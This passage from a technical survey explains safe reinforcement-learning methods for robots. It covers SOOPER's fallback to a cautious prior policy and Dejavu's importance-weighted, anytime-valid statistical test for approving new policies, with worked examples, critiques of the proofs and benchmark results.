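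A simulator can also have the right dynamics and the wrong appearance, like a driving simulator with unrealistic lighting. *PAC Reinforcement Learning without Real-World Feedback* (Zhong, Deshmukh and Scott, 2019) assumes that the simulators and the real world share exactly the same deterministic transitions but differ in observations and rewards. The agent learns a policy that depends on how an environment's observations are distributed, so in the real world it only has to estimate that distribution. It needs no real rewards, and in the most favourable case the number of real episodes grows roughly as H⁴A/ε². But the theorem does not apply if even one transition is wrong, and its guarantee holds only on average over real worlds drawn from the same distribution as the simulators.

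Jiang also proves that the agent must consult the simulator while collecting real data. If it collects all its data first, no algorithm can make the number of episodes depend only on the number of mistakes, even when his other conditions hold. The exploratory policies of Wagenmaker and colleagues meet this requirement because the simulator determines where the agent goes to collect data.

In Jiang's grid, however, the agent finds out that a simulated gate doesn't really exist by trying to go through it. His simulator has to err towards overestimating reward, because the agent never looks for a gate that the simulator leaves out. An agent that must limit harm needs to err towards overestimating the harm its actions will cause.

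### Falling back on a cautious policy

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) combines the two biases in a method called SOOPER. The designer supplies a cautious *prior policy*, which may perform poorly but keeps harm low. This policy can come from recorded data or a simulator, for example through SPiDR. In the real environment, the agent explores with a second policy while it learns a model of the real dynamics.

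Before each action a, the agent checks whether

(cost so far) + γᵗ Q(s, a) < ℓ,

where ℓ is the cost limit. Q(s, a) is a cautious estimate of the future cost of taking this action now and following the prior policy from then on. It adds a penalty at every step for the model's uncertainty. If the check succeeds, the agent takes the action. If it fails, the prior policy takes over until the end of the episode.

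Suppose the limit is 10, the agent has incurred a cost of 4, and the model predicts a further cost of 3 for taking an action and then retreating. An uncertainty penalty of 2 brings the total to 9, so the agent may go ahead, but a penalty of 4 brings it to 11, so the agent has to retreat. SaGui's control-switch brings in the guide only after the first harmful step, whereas SOOPER can act on a prediction of harm.

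In practice, the penalty comes from the disagreement between several neural networks. Unlike SPiDR's simulators, these networks learn from real data, so the penalty shrinks in situations the robot has experienced, and the agent retreats less often.

### What the guarantee assumes, and a gap in its proof

Wendl and colleagues promise that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode, including the early ones. They make three main assumptions:

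- The prior policy meets the limit from the starting states under every version of the dynamics that the designer considers possible, and the true version is among them. For a prior trained in a simulator, the designer has to state how far the simulator's predicted next state can be from the real one at each state-action pair.
- The real dynamics are smooth, with known constants, and the randomness is additive Gaussian noise.
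- The learned model's error bars contain the true dynamics everywhere, with probability at least 1 − δ.

The first assumption again requires a bound on how far the dynamics differ, this time measured in distance instead of probability. But the bound can be much looser than the one ASE needs. With a loose bound, the designer has to choose a cautious prior policy, which the agent can improve later with real data.

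The agent is meant to stay safe because it takes an exploratory action only if it could still retreat afterwards without exceeding the limit on harm. This doesn't quite prove that it will stay safe, because the check counts only harm that has already occurred. An agent that takes a risk and happens to cause no harm may therefore take the same risk again.

Suppose the cost limit is 10 and an action is harmless half the time, but otherwise leads to a state from which even the prior policy incurs a cost of 18. Retreating without taking the action costs nothing. The expected cost of the action is 9, so the check allows it, even if the model is perfect. If the action turns out to be harmless, the agent's cost so far is still 0 and the check allows the action again. Ignoring discounting, the expected cost of this plan is 9 + ½ × 9 = 13.5, which is over the limit. The proof bounds the cost of a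 retreat by an average over all outcomes of the previous action, but the agent retreats only after the bad ones.

The method could avoid this by counting each risk against the limit when the agent takes it. The amount counted, 9 in this example, would be how much the action raises the expected cost compared with retreating at once. If the sum of these amounts and the prior policy's own expected cost has to stay below the limit, the agent can take this risk once but not twice. Without this change, the guarantee is most credible where the cost of a retreat depends little on chance.

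### Learning to need the prior policy less

The agent trains its exploratory policy inside the learned model, where mistakes do no harm. An imagined episode ends whenever the check would trigger a retreat, and the agent then receives a low estimate of the reward the prior policy would earn from there. It therefore learns to avoid retreats whenever it can do better. It also receives a bonus for visiting places where the model is uncertain, so it collects the data that will later relax the check.

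Wendl and colleagues prove that over N episodes the total shortfall from the best safe policy grows at most in proportion to

Γ^(7/2) √N,

where Γ measures how much there is to learn about the dynamics from that much data. The average shortfall per episode is then sure to shrink towards zero only if Γ grows more slowly than about the seventh root of N. That holds for very smooth dynamics but not for rough ones.

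On five simulated tasks in which the prior policy came from a simulator with the wrong dynamics, SOOPER kept the average cost within the limit throughout training. It also earned at least about as much reward as any other method that stayed within the limit. It remained safe when noise that broke the Gaussian assumption disturbed the robot's actions by up to an eighth of their full range.

Another test shows that the prior policy is useful for more than retreating. Wendl and colleagues halved the size of the goal a simulated robot had to reach, but kept a prior policy trained on the larger goal. SOOPER learned the harder task safely. A rival method started from the same policy but used a hand-written braking rule to retreat. It was also safe, but learned more slowly. Agents that learned their exploratory policy from scratch failed to learn the task within 200 episodes.

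The most demanding test used a real race car, which received 60 commands a second and had much the same task as in the SPiDR experiments. The prior policy came from a simulator based on the car's physics, and all further learning took place on the real car. Over five repetitions, the car ended up with roughly twice the reward of the prior policy, and its average cost stayed within the limit throughout training.

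## Testing a policy before it acts: Dejavu

SOOPER keeps a safe policy in reserve, but the robot still has to try new actions in the real environment. Tangri and Calliess avoid this with Dejavu. The robot keeps using its *old policy*, which is already safe, while designers train a *candidate* in a simulator. The candidate can take over only if it passes a statistical test on records of the old policy at work. It doesn't act in the real environment until then, so gathering the evidence adds no new risk. Once it passes, it becomes the old policy for the next round.

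"Safe" has the weaker of its two meanings here: a policy's expected discounted cost must not exceed the limit ℓ.

### Estimating a new policy from old records

Suppose a warehouse robot turns two corners on every run, each either slowly or fast. The old policy takes a corner fast 20% of the time, and the candidate would do so 40% of the time. The candidate is therefore twice as likely to take a corner fast (0.4/0.2) and 0.75 times as likely to take it slowly (0.6/0.8). Multiplying these ratios gives a weight for each recorded run:

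| Corners | Share of recorded runs | Average harm | Weight | Share × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, slow | 0.64 | 0 | 0.5625 | 0.36 |
| Slow, fast | 0.16 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.24 |
| Fast, slow | 0.16 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.24 |
| Fast, fast | 0.04 | 3 | 4 | 0.16 |

The last column contains exactly the shares that the candidate would produce. The old policy's expected harm is 0.44 per run, and the candidate's is 0.24 + 0.24 + 0.16 × 3 = 0.96. With a limit of 0.9, the designers should reject the candidate, and they can tell this without running it.

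This method, *importance weighting*, doesn't require anyone to know the dynamics. The probability of a run is a product of the policy's choice probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. Both policies would face the same real environment, so the transition probabilities cancel:

P_new(run) / P_old(run) = product over t of π_new(aₜ | sₜ) / π_old(aₜ | sₜ).

The designers know both policies exactly, and the records already include the effects of ice, friction and wind. Dejavu weights each step's cost by the product up to that step only, since later choices can't change a cost the robot has already incurred.

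### How the weights grow

Even a ratio of 1.1 at each step multiplies to a weight of about 117 over 50 steps. The average weight is always 1, so if a few runs have very large weights, most of the others must have weights close to zero. The estimate then depends mainly on whether the records include any of those few runs.

*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) gives a formula for the variance of the weights in a simple case. If the old policy goes left 60% of the time and the new one 40%, the variance is about 2,200 after 50 steps and a 67-digit number after 1,000. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the problem across several sciences and concludes that every way around it involves a trade-off. For example, *Discovering High-Quality Chess Puzzles with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rejects ordinary importance weighting over 256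 steps as impractical. Its evaluation drops the weights of earlier steps and limits each remaining weight to between 0.1 and 10, which makes the estimate steadier but biased.

As precautions, Tangri and Calliess penalise the candidate during training for differing from the old policy, which keeps the ratios near 1, and cap the running product, at e ≈ 2.72 in their experiments. This cap is low for a long task, since the product reaches it after about 100 steps if the ratio is 1.01 at every step.

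The cap can make the estimate of harm too low. In the warehouse example, it lowers the weight of the fast–fast runs from 4 to 2.72, which lowers the candidate's estimated harm from 0.96 to about 0.81. The unsafe candidate then appears to meet the limit of 0.9. The designers can measure how much weight the cap removes, because the average weight should be 1. Here it is 0.949, a shortfall of 0.051. The estimate can be too low by at most this shortfall times the largest possible harm of 3, or about 0.15, and in this example the actual error equals that maximum.

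Capping each ratio separately would be worse, because it cuts off high ratios before low ones can offset them. With a discount factor of 0.99, the separate cap would also have to be below about 1.01 to keep the estimate within a usable range. At a cap of 1, the estimate could not on average exceed the old policy's cost, so it would miss all the harm the candidate adds.

### A bound that designers can check at any time

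A finite set of records gives only an estimate of the candidate's cost, so the test needs a margin for sampling error. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh derived a confidence bound for a new policy's reward from weighted records in *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015), then turned the bound into a test for deployment, usually called HCPI, in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015). HCPI uses a fifth of the recorded runs to choose a candidate and the rest to test it, because a policy chosen for looking good on certain data will look better on that data than it is. On a standard task in which a weak car has to climb a hill, the strict version of the test needed 900 runs to approve an improvement, while approximate versions needed as few as 50.

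These tests fix the amount of data in advance. If an engineer checked an ordinary confidence bound after every run and stopped as soon as it looked good, each check would add another chance of stopping on a misleading result. Dejavu instead uses a method that allows any number of checks, from *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020).

The idea is to bet against the claim that the candidate is unsafe. Suppose each run's harm is either 0 or 1, and the candidate is unsafe if its average harm is above 0.2. The tester starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets on low harm. With a bet of size 0.5, a harmless run multiplies the money by 1.1 and a harmful one multiplies it by 0.6. If the true average is 0.2, the bet is fair:

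0.8 × 1.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 1.

If the true average is higher, the tester loses money on average. If the true average is only 0.05, the money typically grows by about 6.7% per run and passes 26.7 units after about 50 runs.

In general, if Y is the harm of the next run on a scale from 0 to 1, m is the limit on the same scale and λ is the size of the bet, each run multiplies the money by

1 + λ(m − Y).

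The tester may change λ between runs but must choose it before seeing the next result. The candidate passes when the money reaches 1/α, where α, the *level* of the test, is the largest acceptable chance of approving an unsafe candidate. Suppose a gambler stops on reaching 1/α and has chance p of getting there. The gambler's average final wealth is then at least p/α. Fair or unfavourable bets can't raise average wealth above the one unit the gambler started with, so p is at most α, however often anyone checks.

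*Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) combined tests of this kind with importance weighting for single decisions. Dejavu extends this to tasks with many steps.

### Dividing an error budget among endless tests

A company that keeps improving its robots will run many tests. If each test has a 7.5% chance of approving an unsafe policy, the bound on the chance of approving at least one passes 100% at the fourteenth test and no longer guarantees anything. The repeated version of HCPI has this weakness because its error bound after k tests is k times the level of one test. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) made this clear when correcting a figure in the original paper.

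One solution is to give each successive test a smaller share of a fixed budget α than the last. Numbering the tests from k = 0, the simple schedule gives test k the share α/((k + 1)(k + 2)). For α = 0.075, the first shares are 0.0375, 0.0125 and 0.00625, and the total never exceeds 0.075. But later tests get such small shares that they become hard to pass, a problem that *Online Control of the Family-wise Error Rate (FWER) for Multi-stage Platform Trials* (2026) also describes for clinical trials.

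Dejavu reduces this problem with a rule from Tian and Ramdas (2019), in *Online control of the familywise error rate*, under which a test that approves its candidate passes its share of the budget to the next test. The share can be reused because the budget only has to cover the first unsafe approval. Every candidate approved before then was safe, and a test of a safe candidate can't produce an unsafe approval, so it uses none of its share.

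Each time a new policy takes over, Dejavu also sets aside part of the new share in case the first candidate fails. With α = 0.075, the levels are:

| Test | Simple schedule | Dejavu, if every candidate passes | Dejavu, if every candidate fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.0375 | 0.0188 | 0.0188 |
| Second | 0.0125 | 0.0271 | 0.0094 |
| Third | 0.0063 | 0.0318 | 0.0031 |
| Fourth | 0.0038 | 0.0348 | 0.0016 |

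If every candidate passes, the level rises towards about 0.048 instead of falling to zero. If every candidate fails, Dejavu's levels are lower than the simple schedule's, but the amount of data a test needs grows only with the logarithm of 1/α, so the third test in the last column needs only about 45% more runs than the first. Dejavu also keeps the records after a failure, so it can test the next candidate without waiting for new ones. After an approval it has to collect new records, because the old ones describe a policy that is no longer in use.

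Tian and Ramdas found that passing shares on made almost no difference when successes were scattered at random, but helped much more when they were clustered at the start. Dejavu should therefore benefit most when a designer can make a long series of small, reliable improvements.

### The lifetime guarantee

Theorem 5.1 in Tangri and Calliess's paper covers every policy that the robot ever uses:

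P(some deployed policy has an expected cost above ℓ) ≤ α₀ + α,

where α₀ is the chance that the first policy was unsafe to begin with. They set α₀ = 0.025 and α = 0.075, so with at least 90% probability no unsafe policy ever takes over. The theorem assumes the following:

- **Bounded costs.** The designers know the largest cost that a single step can have.
- **Capped weights.** The running product of ratios never exceeds a known cap.
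- **An independent candidate.** Nobody trains or chooses the candidate using the current old policy's records or the results of earlier tests on them.
- **A safe start.** The first policy is safe, or has passed a similar test on its own records.
- **Independent runs.** Every run starts afresh, from the same distribution of starting states.
- **Unchanging dynamics.** The real environment behaves the same way after the test as it did in the records.

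The third assumption is easy to break by accident. If a candidate fails, an engineer will naturally want to use the records to find and fix the simulator's errors. But the next candidate would then depend on the records that will test it. The engineer has to either collect new records or wait until a candidate is approved, after which the old records can be used freely.

The last assumption will be false for many robots. Records from the summer are of little use for predicting how a robot will behave in a loading bay that freezes in winter, and a robot that runs continuously may never start afresh. Thomas and colleagues made the same assumption and warned that their guarantees become approximate when it fails. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) argues that designers must reconsider guarantees based on past data whenever conditions change. Tangri and Calliess list changing dynamics and continuous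 operation as future work.

### What a bad simulator costs

The list includes no bound on the dynamics because the test doesn't use the simulator. A simulator that leaves out the wind may produce candidate policies that are unsafe in the wind, but the test uses records from the windy environment. If the simulator is useless, the test rejects one candidate after another and the robot keeps its old policy.

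Simulator quality affects how much real data a test needs, through the *slack* s, the distance between the candidate's real expected cost and the limit. If W is the largest weighted cost that one run could have, then, leaving out a small correction for the end of the run, the expected number of runs before approval is at least

2 ln(1/α) · (W − ℓ)/s.

In one of the experiments, W is about 272 and ℓ is 5. At the level of the first test, even a candidate that never causes harm, and so has a slack of 5, needs about 425 runs to pass. A candidate with an expected cost of 2.5 needs at least 850, and one with a cost of 4 needs at least 2,100. Tangri and Calliess allowed at most 1,024 new runs per test, so the candidate with a cost of 4 would probably fail even though it is safe. To save data, Dejavu stops a test early when the candidate seems unlikely to pass within the limit. Stopping early can't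 approve a bad candidate, though it may reject a good one.

If designers train to a simulated limit below the real one, the simulation lemma guarantees some slack when the simulator's error is small enough. In their experiments, Tangri and Calliess set the two limits equal and made the simulators too optimistic, so any candidate that reached the simulated limit was certain to be unsafe in reality. Only candidates that stayed below it could pass, which probably made the penalty for departing from the old policy especially important.

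### Actions missing from the records

Importance weighting can only reweight what the robot has already done. If the old policy never reverses, the records contain no information about reversing, and computing the ratio for it would mean dividing by zero. Chen and colleagues point out that a single such gap makes the weights for whole runs undefined. Yin, Wang and Wang (2025), in *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures*, therefore treat finite ratios as a necessary condition for this kind of evaluation.

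Missing actions are dangerous in Dejavu because a program that ignores them will underestimate the harm. Suppose the old policy always drives forward safely, while the candidate would reverse half the time and hit a shelf whenever it reversed. Over one step, every record shows a harmless forward move with a ratio of 0.5, so the estimated harm is zero. Thomas and colleagues note that missing actions also make the estimate too low in HCPI, but HCPI estimates reward, so the error makes a new policy look worse than it is.

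The cap on the weights does not rule out missing actions, although Tangri and Calliess say it does. In the reversing example every weight is 0.5, well below the cap, yet the theorem's conclusion is false. The theorem therefore also needs to assume that the old policy gives some probability to every action the candidate might take. A designer can look for violations by averaging the weights, which in this example would give 0.5 instead of 1. The kinds of policy in their experiments normally give every action some probability, so the problem would arise there only in a milder form, when some actions are too rare to appear in the records.

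Dejavu can therefore make a robot do more of what it already does occasionally, and over many replacements a rare action can become common. It can't approve an action the robot has never tried, whereas ASE can if a close analogy exists.

### Results on three benchmarks

Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three tasks with 20 training runs each. The "real" environments were also simulations, with different physics from the ones used for training:

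| Task | What costs 1 per step | Cost limit | How the "real" version differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetahVelocity | Running faster than 3.21 m/s | 5 | Motor gain 10–30% higher, damping up to 20% lower |
| PointGoal | Being in a hazard or by a wall | 8 | Motor gain 10–30% higher, damping 10–35% lower, actions delayed by one step |
| IcyLake | Standing on an icy tile | 1.4 | Moves succeed 30–40% of the time instead of 50% |

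The cost limits apply to discounted cost. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a cost limit of 5, the robot can exceed the speed limit on about 5% of steps if it does so at a steady rate.

The experiments compare Dejavu with three other methods. CPO learns directly in the real environment. SPiDR trains on many simulators, with a penalty for disagreement between them, and deploys each policy without testing it first. HCPI uses real data both to propose candidate policies and to test them.

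| Method | Real steps used (HalfCheetahVelocity / PointGoal / IcyLake) | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 10 million / 10 million / 1 million | Often deployed unsafe policies | Highest |
| SPiDR | None | Safe | Lower than Dejavu's |
| HCPI | 9.86 million / 9.86 million / 0.98 million | Safe | Hardly improved |
| Dejavu | 9.57 million / 8.65 million / 0.80 million | Within its promised failure rate | Highest of the three safe methods |

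The result against HCPI doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the better test. HCPI had to derive each candidate from 64 real episodes, while Dejavu trained each of its candidates with 4.1 million simulated steps. Running both tests on the same candidates would separate the effect of the test from the effect of how the candidates were produced.

SPiDR's count of zero real steps is also a little misleading, because it leaves out the trials that Tangri and Calliess used to tune its penalty. Even so, a designer who can't run millions of real steps may prefer SPiDR despite its lower reward. The two methods can also be combined, since Dejavu can test policies from any source, including those trained with SPiDR.

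The results support the theorem less strongly than they seem to. With 20 runs per task, even a perfect record would be inconclusive, since a method that fails 10% of the time has a 12% chance of completing all 20 without a failure. More importantly, the experiments violated the assumption that the capped weights average 1. The averages were 0.80 on HalfCheetahVelocity, 0.92 on PointGoal and 0.98 on IcyLake.

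If the missing weight were spread evenly over the steps, the estimated cost could be too low by as much as 20 on HalfCheetahVelocity, where the limit is 5. It could be too low by as much as 8 on PointGoal, which equals the limit, and by about 1.3 on IcyLake, just under the limit. The true errors were probably much smaller, because the early steps count most and their weights have had less time to grow. But the theorem doesn't guarantee the safety that Tangri and Calliess observed. They could restore the guarantee by raising the cap until it no longer removed any weight, or by keeping the candidates closer to the old policy. Doubling the cap would roughly double the number of runs needed for a harmless candidate, and keeping the candidates closer would slow progress.
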